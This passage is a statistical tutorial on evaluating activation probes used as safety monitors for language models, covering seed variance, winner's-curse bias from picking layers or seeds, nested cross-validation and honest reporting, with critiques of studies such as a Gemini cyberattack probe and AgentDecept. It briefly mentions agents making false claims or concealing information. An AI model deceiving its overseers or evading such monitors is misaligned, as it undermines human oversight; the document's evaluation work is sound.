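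Nadeau and Bengio (2003) proposed a correction in *Inference for the Generalization Error*. For J random splits whose scores have a standard deviation of s, it gives

variance of the mean = s² × (1/J + n_test / n_train).

The second term accounts for the overlap and doesn't shrink with more splits. It comes from assuming that the scores on any two splits have a correlation equal to the share of the data used for testing, here 0.2. This is the design effect again, with the splits treated as members of one cluster. The assumed correlation is a rule of thumb, so the true one may be higher or lower.

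The next table applies the correction to 80/20 splits with a standard deviation of 0.02.

| Splits | Usual standard error | Corrected standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.010 |

With 100 splits, the usual formula understates the error by a factor of five. A developer could make almost any difference between two probes look significant by resplitting the data enough times.

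Cho and colleagues used t-tests across their three seeds to compare probes with methods based on output uncertainty. These tests treat overlapping splits as independent, but the main conclusion doesn't depend on that. On Qwen2-7B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.94, and semantic entropy, the best-known output method, had 0.58. If the difference had a standard deviation of 0.02 across splits, it would be 31 standard errors from zero by the usual formula and 24 by the formula corrected for overlap.

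Repeated cross-validation has the same limitation. Subhnil and colleagues trained another classifier to distinguish two types of failure and repeated five-fold cross-validation six times on the same problems. They decided in advance that it had to beat the best method that didn't use activations by at least 0.05 AUROC. The average lead was 0.055 for the 8B model, which passed, and 0.049 for the 4B model, which failed. In every repetition, for both models, the interval for the lead included 0.05. Repetition reduced the variation caused by how the problems were split into folds, but there was still too little data to tell whether either model's true lead was above or below 0.05.

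### How many seeds are enough?

For estimating a mean score, more seeds stop being useful once σ²_seed / S is small compared with σ²_test. Keeping it below a tenth requires

S ≥ 10 × (σ_seed / σ_test)².

With a seed standard deviation of 0.015 and a test-set standard error of 0.04, the formula gives two seeds. With SPANUQ's seed standard deviation of 0.007 and a test-set standard error of 0.0025, it gives 79. But the developer has to know σ_seed to use the formula, and two seeds are far too few to estimate it. Ten to twenty runs are a reasonable minimum for that.

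Comparing two designs usually takes more seeds than evaluating one. If each version's scores have a standard deviation of 0.007 across seeds, a developer would need about 22 seeds per version for an 80% chance of finding SPANUQ's gain of 0.006 on its test set statistically significant. Using the same seed for both versions doesn't give them matching starting weights if one has extra components. It does help when the seed controls the data split, because both versions then use the same examples.

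Training time limits how many seeds or splits are practical. A logistic regression probe on saved activations often trains in seconds, so there is little reason to stop at three splits. Training one SPANUQ probe took between 2.7 and 9.3 hours on a single H100 GPU, and one run for each of the five language models took about 25 hours in total. Running twenty seeds for all five would take about 500 hours.

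When computing time is limited, Bouthillier and colleagues recommend varying as many sources of variation as possible in every run, including the data split. The individual scores then differ more, but their average is closer to what the procedure achieves in general, because no single split or starting point affects all of them. In their experiments, this approximated the ideal method, which repeats the entire search for good settings in every run, with about 1/51 of the computation. To learn where the variation comes from, a developer still has to change one source at a time.

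These calculations assume that scores spread evenly around their mean, but some probes train well with most seeds and fail badly with a few. If one seed in ten fails, there is a 73% chance of seeing no failures in three runs and a 35% chance of seeing none in ten. A developer would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

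## What does picking the best seed, layer or threshold do to the score?

A developer who trains a probe on each of a language model's 32 layers will usually keep the layer with the highest score. That layer may be better than the others, but its score probably also benefited from chance in the examples used to choose it. The score is therefore higher, on average, than the same probe would get on new examples. The same happens when a developer picks the best of several seeds, pooling methods or thresholds and reports the winning score. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (2026), which involved choosing among a large number of prediction methods, calls this the "winner's curse".

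### The best of 32 equal layers

Suppose all 32 layers have a true AUROC of 0.90, and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.03. The largest of the 32 errors is on average 2.07 standard deviations above zero, or about 0.06. The highest-scoring layer therefore has a measured AUROC of 0.96 on average, although its true AUROC is 0.90.

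McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, use a simple approximation for the expected largest of K errors, in standard deviations:

S(K) = Φ⁻¹((K − 0.5) / K),

where Φ⁻¹(q) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability q. For 32 candidates it gives 2.15, slightly more than the exact 2.07, because they chose the version that errs on the safe side.

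Real layers are less independent than this because they are scored on the same test examples and neighbouring layers make similar mistakes. If the errors in any two layers' scores have a correlation of r, each error can be split into a part that all layers share and a part specific to that layer. The shared part raises or lowers every score equally, so only the layer-specific part affects which layer scores highest. The standard deviation of that part is √(1 − r) times that of the whole error.

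| Candidates | Average excess, independent errors | Average excess, correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.017 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.046 | 0.021 |
| 32 | 0.062 | 0.028 |
| 100 | 0.075 | 0.034 |
| 1,000 | 0.097 | 0.043 |

The excess grows quickly over the first ten candidates and slowly after that. It is smaller when one candidate is clearly better than the rest, because that candidate would be picked even without a lucky score.

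Picking the best result distorts comparisons between methods that had different numbers of attempts. *Test Error Estimation after Model Selection Using Validation Error* (2018) gives an example in which the best versions of two methods have validation errors of 0.10 and 0.06, but the second can still have the higher expected test error. In the earlier example, comparing the best of 32 probes with a text classifier that had only one attempt gives the probe an advantage of up to 0.06.

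### Choosing on validation data

Picking the best-scoring seed, layer or threshold doesn't harm the probe itself, but reporting the score that decided the choice tends to overstate the probe's performance. In one of McLatchie and Vehtari's simulations, the chosen model was hardly worse than the best one available, even where its apparent score was far too high. Scoring only the chosen layer on separate test data removes the bias, because luck on one set of examples is independent of luck on the other.

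The developer can still choose a poor layer. Suppose the layers' true AUROCs do differ, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best of 32 layers is then about 0.041 above the average. The share of this gain that the developer gets depends on the number of validation positives. The next table uses Hanley and McNeil's formula at an AUROC of about 0.90 with many negatives, and assumes the layers' errors are unrelated.

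| Validation positives | Standard error | Winner's apparent lead over the average layer | Real lead | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.015 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.019 |
| 50 | 0.03 | 0.075 | 0.023 | 0.052 |
| 12 | 0.06 | 0.131 | 0.013 | 0.118 |

When a developer picks the best-scoring layer using only 12 positives, its measured score is higher, and its true score lower, than when the choice is based on more positives. Testing the chosen layer on a separate test set would reveal its true score, but the developer would still have passed over a better layer.

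*PRISM* is an extreme case of choosing a layer on a small validation set. Bonás and colleagues chose the layer on 16 validation scenarios, chose the strength of their intervention on another 17, and measured its effect on 40 more. They warn that the first validation set has limited reliability because its only two positive responses for Qwen3.5-9B came from one family of related scenarios. Missing one of those two responses would have lowered a layer's balanced accuracy by 25 percentage points.

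There were also fewer independent negatives than the 2,560 responses suggest. The responses came from 80 prompts, 32 for each, and the probe gives all 32 the same score because it reads the activations before the response begins. Its total of 2 hits and roughly 158 false alarms is consistent with five flagged prompts. A badly chosen layer could have weakened the intervention, but the reported effect was measured on separate test scenarios, so choosing the layer did not inflate it. The probes' balanced accuracies are likely to be too high because they were measured on the same responses used to choose the layer.

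### Nested cross-validation

A developer with little data may not want to give up examples for a separate test set. Ordinary cross-validation does not remove the need for one if the developer tries many settings and reports the best average over the folds. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* notes a tendency to report results this way.

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured how much picking the best setting lowers the estimated error. They simulated at least 1,000 datasets of 40 examples, 20 from each class, with 6,000 random features that had the same distribution in both classes, so every classifier's true error rate was 50%. They tuned two kinds of classifier by cross-validation. The best setting's cross-validation error averaged 37.8% for one kind and 41.7%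 for the other. For the first kind, it was below 30% in 18.5% of the datasets.

Nested cross-validation repeats the whole search inside each fold:

1. Divide the examples into outer folds, keeping related examples together.
2. Set one outer fold aside.
3. Run an ordinary cross-validation on the remaining examples (the inner loop) to choose the layer, penalty, threshold and anything else that is open.
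4. Retrain the chosen version on all the remaining examples and score it once on the fold that was set aside.
5. Repeat this for every outer fold and combine the results.

*Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) illustrates nested cross-validation with five outer and two inner folds. Choosing among 32 layers this way takes 5 × (32 × 2 + 1) = 325 training runs, which is feasible for a logistic regression probe on saved activations.

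With the nested method, Varma and Simon's estimate for the first classifier averaged 54.2%. Their outer loop left out one example at a time, so the left-out example's class was the smaller one in training, 19 against 20, which tilted the prediction towards the other class. This is a more likely cause of the excess over 50% than the one they give, training on 39 examples instead of 40, because one more example can't help when there is nothing to learn. Larger stratified folds largely avoid this problem.

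The result describes the whole search procedure. Each outer fold may choose a different layer, so the developer runs the inner search once more on all the data to get a probe for use. The inner choices are also unreliable when there are few positives. With 20 positives and five outer folds, the inner loop gets 16, which two inner folds split into eight for training and eight for choosing. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) adds that nesting cannot correct for wrong labels, an unrepresentative sample or an outer split that separates related examples.

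*Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications* (2018) objects to the amount of computation nesting requires. It examines whether nesting leads to a better choice of classifier, not whether the chosen classifier's score is accurate. A developer who accepts the objection and chooses with ordinary cross-validation still needs data not used in that choice to measure the score.

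The selection effect can reverse a conclusion. *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?* (August 2026) tried to reduce the noise in comparisons between models by adjusting for one of hundreds of quantities logged during training, such as the size of the gradients. The adjustment seemed useful in 44 of 45 cases when the quantity was chosen using all 50 runs, but it made things worse in 39 of the 45 when the choice used only the roughly 40 runs in the training folds.

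### Thresholds that maximise F1 on the test set

The threshold can also be tuned on the wrong data. Some software tries every threshold on the test set and reports the highest F1. This raises F1 but doesn't affect AUROC.

A probe that assigns random scores to a test set with 2 positives and 98 negatives can do no better in the long run than flag everything, which gives an F1 of 0.039. But on any one test set, a positive may happen to get the fifth-highest score, and a threshold just below it gives an F1 of at least 0.29. Averaged over all possible rankings, the F1 at the best threshold for each ranking is 0.124, about three times the probe's long-run best.

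Picking the best of 100 thresholds on the test set inflates the score less than picking the best of 100 independent candidates would, because neighbouring thresholds flag almost the same examples. The inflation also shrinks as the number of positives grows. Choosing the threshold on validation data and then freezing it avoids the problem. The validation data need the same share of positives as the test set, because the threshold with the highest F1 depends on that share.

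### Correcting for many comparisons

Selection also affects claims that one probe beats another. Suppose a developer compares each of 32 layers with an equally good baseline, using the usual 5% significance level. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false "significant" result is 81%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, so each of the 32 needs a p-value of 0.16% or less. The correction is valid however correlated the comparisons are, but it is stricter than necessary when they are strongly correlated. Even if every disagreement favours the same monitor, it then takes eleven disagreements to pass McNemar's exact test, instead of six. On a test set with 20 positives, eleven disagreements amount to a difference of 55 percentage points in the true-positive rate.

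Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni's and rejects at least as many null hypotheses. The developer sorts the p-values (the probabilities of a result at least this extreme if there were no difference) from smallest to largest. For m comparisons, the developer then compares the smallest with 5%/m, the next with 5%/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its limit. P-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 all pass Holm's method, but only 0.01 passes Bonferroni's limit of 0.0167.

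McLatchie and Vehtari propose a quicker check that needs no p-values. They estimate the spread σ of the candidates' leads over a baseline and treat the candidates as practically equivalent if the largest lead is below S(K) × σ. This cutoff is low because it is roughly the average size of the largest lead that luck produces. The best of 32 equal, independent candidates exceeds it about 40% of the time. Limiting that risk to 5% requires a cutoff of 2.95σ instead of 2.15σ.

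A bootstrap can account for the correlation between candidates. In each resample of the test examples, the developer measures how far each candidate's lead rises above its original value and keeps the largest rise. A lead is convincing if it exceeds the 95th percentile of these largest rises. All of these corrections guard against falsely claiming that the winner is better than what it is compared with, but they don't remove the bias in its score.

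### The weighted error in the Gemini study

In a Google DeepMind study published in January 2026, Kramár and colleagues trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks from the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. To compare probes by a single number across nine groups of test prompts, they gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary prompts, 2 to false alarms on harmless questions about cybersecurity ("hard negatives"), and 5 to missed attacks. The table shows the errors of the probe they selected for further experiments. For five groups, the number of examples is inferred from the printed percentages, because the appendix either doesn't list the group separately or gives a number that doesn't match them.

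| Test group | Weight | Examples | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary prompts | 50 | 33,132 | 0.7% |
| Long ordinary prompts | 50 | 812 | 1.23% |
| Short hard negatives | 2 | 149 | 6.71% |
| Multi-turn hard negatives | 2 | 61 | 11.48% |
| Short attacks | 5 | 431 | 8.58% |
| Long attacks | 5 | 231 | 3.03% |
| Multi-turn attacks | 5 | 259 | 26.25% |
| Known jailbreaks | 5 | 17,108 | 2.41% |
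| Attacks rewritten as stories | 5 | 431 | 42.46% |

The published totals can be reproduced only by first averaging the error rates that share a weight, a step missing from the printed formula. The averages here are 0.97%, 9.1% and 16.5%, so the weighted error is

(50 × 0.97 + 2 × 9.1 + 5 × 16.5) / 57 = 2.6%.

A monitor that never raises an alarm has a weighted error of 5/57, or 8.8%. Two of the probes Kramár and colleagues tested did worse. A linear probe with simple averaging has a weighted error of 6.2%, but it misses 59% of attacks on average and 99% of the long ones.

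Kramár and colleagues also chose the weights after seeing results. They first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, found that the probes missed far too many attacks, and changed the weight once, to 5. They publish both versions.

| Classifier | Weights 5, 2 and 50 | Weights 1, 2 and 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 2.04% | 1.32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 2.21% | 0.94% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% | 0.88% |
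| Attention probe | 3.53% | 0.94% |
| Linear probe, averaging | 6.18% | 1.63% |
| Never raises an alarm | 8.77% | 1.89% |

The selected probe beats both language models with the old weights but loses to both with the new ones. According to the text, a close relative of this probe outperforms all the language models, but with the final weights its error is 2.50%, higher than that of Flash or Pro.

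### The best of 100 seeds

Kramár and colleagues trained each probe with 100 seeds and kept the seed with the lowest weighted error on validation data. Compared with the median seed, this lowered weighted test error by a mean of 0.008 and a median of 0.003 across ten kinds of probe. For one linear probe, the chosen seed was slightly worse than the median one.

The kind of probe mattered more. The median seed had a test loss of 0.064 for the averaging linear probe and 0.025 for the best architecture (0.027 in the appendix). Some of this gap may come from training. In a separate experiment with Gemma-2 9B, the study's linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.944 for logistic regression in earlier work. Kramár and colleagues attribute the difference to training settings tuned for much larger probes.

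Picking the seed with the lowest test loss would have lowered the loss by 0.021 on average. Picking it on validation data achieved about a third of that reduction. Kramár and colleagues suggest that a better mix of validation data might close some of the gap, which is plausible because their validation set covers only two of the nine groups, short ordinary prompts and short attacks. But the seed with the lowest test loss was picked from 100 using the test set itself, so part of its advantage is luck that can't be predicted from any validation set.

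An automated search multiplies the number of candidates. Kramár and colleagues tried about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, building on the versions that score best. If 2,500 designs were equally good and their errors independent, the best would look 3.5 standard deviations better than it was. They believe that a large early improvement came from "climbing randomness", since some seeds happen to suit the metric, and they reduced the noise by scoring each design with several seeds. The search also used some long prompts that they reserved for testing in the main experiments, although the resulting design also did well on another model and other data.

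Each frequency in the table is an estimate of how often the row's probe would have a lower test loss than the column's probe if both were trained with 100 new seeds and the best seed for each were chosen on validation data. The selected probe scores windows of ten tokens and uses the highest window score. The second row shows the same trained probe with its token scores combined differently.

| | Linear, averaging | Linear, running average | Attention | MultiMax |
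|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 1.0 | 1.0 | > 0.996 | > 0.999 |
| Same probe, highest token scores | > 0.999 | > 0.999 | > 0.91 | > 0.99 |
| AlphaEvolve design | 1.0 | 1.0 | > 0.96 | > 0.99 |

MultiMax probes add up the highest token scores from several sets of weights. The three leading probes can't be ranked, because the selected probe beat the AlphaEvolve design with a frequency of 0.51 and its own variant with 0.48. The study describes all three as significantly better than all the baselines, but 0.91 is below the usual threshold of 0.95. A Bonferroni correction for the table's 12 comparisons would raise the threshold to 0.996, and 0.96 would then be too low as well.

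### Two kinds of error bar

The study's confidence intervals for probes come from a smoothed bootstrap over seeds:

1. Take the validation loss and test loss of each of the 100 trained probes.
2. Convert the test losses to log-odds, so that no later step can produce a loss below 0 or above 1.
3. Leave out seeds whose training failed, and replace every remaining pair of losses with a small cloud of possible pairs around it. The clouds together form a smooth distribution (a kernel density estimate).
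4. Draw a new set of pairs from this distribution, as many as there were seeds.
5. Pick the pair with the lowest validation loss, convert its test loss back from log-odds, and record it.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 20,000 times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the recorded losses are the ends of the interval.

An ordinary bootstrap would resample the 100 original pairs without smoothing. The seed with the lowest validation loss would be selected in the 63% of resamples that include it, and the top three seeds would account for 95% of selections. The interval would therefore depend on little more than three test losses. Smoothing avoids this but adds some variation. With 100 seeds and the usual rule for how much to smooth, the simulated losses spread about 10% more widely than the real ones.

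These intervals estimate how much the test loss would change with 100 other seeds. They leave out test-set sampling error because every simulated probe is scored on the same test prompts. The prompted language models have no seeds and ran once, so the study instead uses the binomial formula for each test group and adds up the weighted variances. That interval covers only test-set sampling error. Because a probe's error bar and a language model's error bar in the same chart measure different things, comparing their lengths or checking for overlap does not show which classifier is better.

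Kramár and colleagues explain this in an appendix, where they say that seeds cause more variation than the test set. For the selected probe, the two sources of variation seem about equal. Its median seed had a test loss of 0.027 and its best seed 0.022, which implies a standard deviation between seeds of about 0.002 if the losses are normally distributed. Applying the study's binomial formula to the error rates and group sizes above also gives a standard error of 0.002. An interval that covered both sources would be roughly 1.4 times as wide as one that covered only one.

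About 70% of that sampling variance comes from the 812 long ordinary prompts, on which the probe raised 10 false alarms. One more false alarm would increase the weighted error by 0.05 percentage points, which is half the gap between the selected probe and the AlphaEvolve design.

The study also tested a combination in which the probe decides the clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the remaining prompts, about 8% of the total. The interval for this combination includes the probe's seed variation and the language model's sampling error, but still leaves out the probe's sampling error. Kramár and colleagues picked the combination's best operating point from a curve computed on the test data, which they consider harmless because only one parameter varied. One parameter can still take many values, as the F1 example shows, but neighbouring values give similar results, so the bias is probably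 small.

Rates for single groups are much less certain than the weighted total. The false-positive rates for multi-turn conversations are all multiples of 1/61, and the attack rates fit 259 conversations, which together match the 320 multi-turn test conversations in the appendix. An early AlphaEvolve design has a false-positive rate of 1.64%, or 1 in 61, with a Wilson interval of about 0.3% to 8.7%. The selected probe's rate is 11.48%, or 7 in 61, with an interval of 5.7% to 21.8%. McNemar's test would give a p-value of 3.1% at best, if the early design's one false alarm was among the selected probe's seven. That p-value doesn't account for picking the largest difference from the 120 possible pairs of the table's 16 classifiers.

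## What should a report of probe results contain?

A report should include the four counts in the confusion matrix, so that readers can recompute the monitor's rates and confidence intervals and work out its precision at any prevalence. Percentages alone are not enough, because 75% could mean 3 of 4 positives or 300 of 400. The report should also describe the choices behind a score, such as how many layers the developer tried, because an AUROC of 0.95 is stronger evidence when it comes from the only layer tried than when it is the best of 32.

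### A worked report

Suppose a developer has trained an attention probe to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, and fixed its threshold before looking at the test data. A short report of the results, all of them invented, could read:

> The test set has 40 harmful and 400 harmless prompts, each from a different conversation, and none of these conversations supplied training or validation prompts. The threshold is the tenth-highest score among 1,000 separate harmless prompts, for a target false-positive rate of 1%. At this threshold the probe caught 30 of 40 harmful prompts (75%, 95% Wilson interval 60% to 86%) and flagged 4 of 400 harmless ones (1%, 0.4% to 2.5%). Its AUROC was 0.95, with a standard error of 0.024 by Hanley and McNeil's formula. If 0.1% of real prompts were harmful and the detection and false-positive rates stayed the same, about 7% of alarms would be correct. A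 word-count classifier with a threshold set the same way caught 24 of the same 40 harmful prompts. The probe alone caught 9 and the word-count classifier alone caught 3 (exact McNemar test, p = 0.15), so it is unclear which detects more.

The 7% is uncertain too. Combining the lowest true-positive rate with the highest false-positive rate gives a precision of 2%, and the opposite combination gives 18%. This range is wider than a 95% interval because it assumes that both estimates are off by their full margin at once. Drawing the two rates from separate Beta posteriors gives a 95% interval of about 3% to 16%.

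Most of this uncertainty comes from having only four false alarms. The upper end of the interval for the false-positive rate is more than six times the lower end, compared with 1.4 times for the true-positive rate. With 40 false alarms in 4,000 negatives, combining the ends of the two intervals would give a precision of 4% to 10%. A developer who wants to know the precision in real use should therefore collect more negatives in this case, although they would do little to reduce the uncertainty in the AUROC, which is limited by the 40 positives.

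The report still lacks the results for other seeds. One sentence is enough:

> We trained the probe with five seeds, changing the starting weights and the order of the training examples but not the data split. The AUROCs on the same test set were 0.950, 0.938, 0.957, 0.929 and 0.946 (mean 0.944, standard deviation 0.011). All other results are for the first seed, which we chose before testing.

Without the last clause, readers could not rule out that the developer had picked the main result from the five. The standard deviation between seeds is less than half the standard error from the test set, so adding positives to the test set would improve the estimate more than running more seeds.

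### What to state, and why

| What to state | Why it matters | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Positives and negatives in the test set, and the number of clusters in each class | The width of an interval depends on the number of independent examples in that class | 40 and 400, each from its own conversation |
| Prevalence in the training, validation and test data | Accuracy, precision and F1 change with it, and so does the best threshold | 9.1% in all three |
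| Scores of trivial baselines | A classifier that ignores its input can score well | Accuracy of 96.8%, against 90.9% for never raising an alarm |
| How the developer set the threshold, and on which data | A threshold tuned on the test set inflates F1 and detection rates | Tenth-highest score of 1,000 separate harmless prompts |
| What each error bar covers, and its formula | An error bar from seeds leaves out test-set sampling error, and the reverse | Wilson intervals and Hanley and McNeil's formula, both for sampling error |
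| What the seed changed | A seed that changes the data split mixes two sources of variation | Starting weights and order of examples |
| Every seed's score | A mean can hide a failed run | Five AUROCs |
| How many candidates the developer compared, and on which data | The best of many candidates owes part of its score to luck | 12 layers, on validation data |
| Whether comparisons used the same test examples | Pairing changes the interval for the difference | Same 40 positives, with 9 and 3 caught by only one classifier |

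A report should also give the number of examples the developer left out, and the reason. McKenzie and colleagues discarded test conversations that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous or labelled with low confidence, so their scores apply to the clearer cases. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang and colleagues report the share of runs that received a definite label, which ranged from 85% to 99% across nine agents.

### A poor results sentence and its repair

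The same experiment could have led to this sentence:

> The probe reliably detects cyberattack requests, with 97% accuracy, 91% precision and an AUROC of 0.957 ± 0.005, and outperforms a word-count classifier.

The numbers are all correct. They describe the third seed, whose probe caught 31 positives and raised 3 false alarms, but they give a misleading picture of it:

- A monitor that never raises an alarm has an accuracy of 91% on this test set.
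- The precision of 91% applies where 9.1% of prompts are harmful. At a prevalence of 0.1% it would be about 9%.
- The AUROC of 0.957 is the best of five seeds on the test set itself.
- The ±0.005 is the standard error of the mean over five seeds. The sampling error from the test set is about five times as large.
- "Reliably" describes a probe that missed 9 of 40 attacks, and "outperforms" rests on about a dozen prompts.

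A better version is longer, but a reader can check it:

> The probe flagged 30 of 40 harmful prompts (75%, 95% interval 60% to 86%) and 4 of 400 harmless prompts (1%, 95% interval 0.4% to 2.5%). At these rates, if 0.1% of prompts were harmful, about 7% of the flagged prompts would be harmful. The comparison with a word-count classifier was inconclusive.

The AUROC and the results from the other seeds can go in a table. If there is room for only the two counts or the AUROC, the counts are more useful because they measure the monitor's performance at the threshold it would use.

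### The NeurIPS checklist

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS requires authors to submit a checklist with each paper, and rejects papers that lack one without review. In the guidelines as of April 2026, NeurIPS lets authors answer "yes" to the question on error bars if the results behind their main claims come with error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests. The authors should then state:

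- which source of variation the error bars cover, such as the train/test split or the starting weights;
- how they calculated them, for instance with a formula or a bootstrap;
- what they assumed, such as normally distributed errors;
- whether an error bar shows the standard deviation or the standard error.

The guidelines also warn against symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values, such as a negative error rate. This is a risk for monitors, whose rates are often close to 0 or 1.

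A paper can follow all of these rules and still omit most of what the table above lists. The checklist has a separate question about data splits and the choice of settings, but none about the number of positives, the prevalence in real use, trivial baselines or pairing. Authors can also choose which variation to measure. An error bar from three training runs, labelled as such, satisfies the guidelines even if the test set has 20 positives and sampling error is much larger.

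Authors may also answer "no" if they give a reason, and NeurIPS accepts the amount of computation required as one. That can justify using few seeds for a large probe, but not leaving out the interval for the test set, which needs no retraining and takes one line of code once the counts are known.

*Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni, 2026) studies errors in generated text and does not use probes, but its answer shows how much the rules leave open. The answer specifies a 95% bootstrap interval with 10,000 resamples, and counts a difference as significant if its interval excludes zero. It doesn't specify whether the bootstrap resampled single outputs or whole tasks. One test had 10 outputs for each of 50 programming tasks, so the two methods could give quite different intervals.

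Recht (2025), in *Standard error of what now*, objects to the growth of NeurIPS's rules on reporting error bars. In 2022, the conference asked a short question about whether authors had reported them. Recht writes that a "statistics creep" began in 2023 because someone on the steering committee wanted a longer set of rules, and he attributes the further additions of 2024 to lobbying by an unknown person. He accepts that it is sensible to check whether a randomised method gives stable results. As his title suggests, it is often unclear what an error bar measures. For a safety monitor, it should measure the error in the rates that the monitor would have on further traffic from the same source. If authors have to name the source of variation, readers can at least see when an error bar measures something else.

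### What six studies reported

The next table compares six probe papers from 2025 and 2026, five of which appear in earlier sections. In the sixth, *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They designed the probes to need evidence from several stretches of text, so that a single technical term would not trigger them.

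| Study | Size of the test data | Error bars on probe scores | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues | Between 43 and 1,492 of each class per dataset | Training runs | 3, or 5 in one experiment |
| Kramár and colleagues | Listed for some groups; readers have to infer five | Seeds | 100 |
| He and colleagues | About 7,000 positives and 11,000 negatives in one test set | None with the headline gains | None with the headline gains |
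| Li and colleagues | 20 positives and about 200 negatives per type of injection | Test runs | One trained probe |
| Zhang and colleagues, *AgentDecept* | 37 positives and 295 negatives for false claims | None in the results table | None in the results table |
| Subhnil and colleagues | Listed for each group of solutions | Test problems, or seeds in one comparison | 5 for each neural-network probe |

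Test-set sampling error is missing from four of the six rows. McKenzie and colleagues also gave no error bars for the language models they prompted as a comparison, arguing that the method is deterministic and "error bars do not make sense" for it. A deterministic method has no variation between runs, but its score still has test-set sampling error. On their smallest dataset, with 43 examples of each class, an AUROC of 0.90 has a standard error of 0.035, whether it comes from a probe or a prompted language model.

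Their figure captions describe the probes' error bars as 95% intervals over three runs but don't give the formula. The formula matters with so few runs, because the usual interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side of the mean is less than half as wide as the interval of 4.30 standard errors that the t-distribution requires for three values.

They report their choices more openly than their errors. They chose layer 31 based on an early cross-validation and disclose that a later one favoured layer 30. They also kept the attention probe, which did best on the development data, as their main probe, although another kind scored slightly higher on the test data. Switching probes because of the test scores would have biased the headline score upward.

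He et al. report their results to a hundredth of a percentage point. For an AUROC of 97.40% on 7,000 positives and 11,000 negatives, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of about 0.14 percentage points, so the last digit carries no information. Their headline result is a 35.55% improvement in the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate. If the older probe caught 40% of attacks, the new one would catch 54% if the improvement is relative, or 76% if it is in percentage points. Reporting both probes' true-positive rates would show which is meant.

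Two other details affect how well He and colleagues' results generalize. Their detection rates use a threshold set to give a 1% false positive rate on each test set's negatives, and a developer could not have known that threshold in advance. Also, the positives in the test set above come from deliberate attacks and the negatives from ordinary chats. These may differ in style as well as harmfulness, so a probe could score well by detecting style. This is less likely in another of their test sets, which takes both classes from one collection of conversations about biology.

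*AgentDecept* gives no intervals in its results table, but it does give the numbers of positives and negatives, so a reader can calculate Wilson intervals for all its detection rates. Reporting the number of clusters would also help, because the benchmark's 477 task variants were built from 257 original tasks, and some of the 37 positives may be runs of closely related tasks.

The fullest report comes from Subhnil and colleagues, whose probes are meant to detect failed reasoning in mathematics rather than safety problems. For each probe, they list what the seed changed. They compute intervals by resampling whole problems and say which comparisons are paired. Their probe for wrong answers had an AUROC of 0.81, about 0.04 higher than that of a classifier that used only features of the text. The interval for this difference excluded zero, but they reported that the difference fell short of the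 0.05 they had required in advance.

They also published the result of a leaky split for comparison. With the 4B model, they tested whether their probe missed one type of failure more often than another, and required a difference of at least 0.08. When they divided the data by solution, 97.6% of the validation solutions shared a problem with the training data, and the difference was 0.085, which would have met the threshold. When they divided it by problem, the difference was only 0.037, so the test failed. They disclose that they no longer have the script that generated their labels and can't reconstruct which solutions one of the probes was trained on.

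### When to report counts or an inconclusive result

When a test set has fewer than ten positives, listing the rank of each one takes little space and is more informative than a single score. Suppose a test set has 3 positives and 200 negatives, and the probe ranks the positives first, fourth and ninetieth. The AUROC is 0.85, which suggests a moderately good probe. The ranks show that two positives were near the top and the third was below 87 negatives. The developer can then read the third example and look for a reason it ranked so low, which may be more useful than any confidence interval.

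The same applies to a rare category within a larger test. The combined detector in *AgentDecept* had 39 positives, and 37 of them contained a false claim. Its detection rate is therefore almost no evidence of how well it catches runs in which the agent only concealed information or used evasive wording. Zhang and colleagues give no separate scores for those categories, and note that their strongest results concern false claims.

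Ranking two classifiers takes more data than describing one. In the worked report, the probe caught 15 percentage points more of the positives than the word-count classifier, with a paired interval of about −1 to 31 points. That interval is compatible with no difference and with a very large one, so the report should call the comparison inconclusive rather than say that the probe is better or that the two are equally good. If the observed rates were the true ones, a developer would need roughly 100 positives for an 80% chance of a significant result.

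Fixing a minimum useful difference in advance, as Subhnil and colleagues did, makes it easier to tell an inconclusive result from a negative one. If the whole interval lies above the minimum, the advantage is large enough to matter. If the whole interval lies below it, any advantage is too small, even if it is not zero. If the interval includes the minimum, the result is inconclusive. This rule is stricter than the one Subhnil and colleagues used, which compares the measured lead with the minimum and only requires the interval to exclude zero. Under the stricter rule, their lead of 0.055 in telling two types of failure apart would be inconclusive rather than a pass.

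Elsewhere they do use the label "inconclusive", for their early attempts to find the step at which a solution failed. Those attempts used between 55 and 134 failed solutions. On a later test with 2,289, the probes found the step within two places in 46.3% of cases on average, and a rule based on length did so in 46.9%. With 55 solutions, each percentage would have had a standard error of almost 7 points, so either method could easily have scored higher.

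Inconclusive counts are still worth publishing, because other developers can combine them with their own. If two further tests of the same two classifiers, with 40 new positives each, also split 9 to 3, the combined split would be 27 to 9. The exact McNemar test would give a p-value of 0.4%, although none of the three tests was significant by itself. The calculation is valid only if developers publish such tests regardless of the result.
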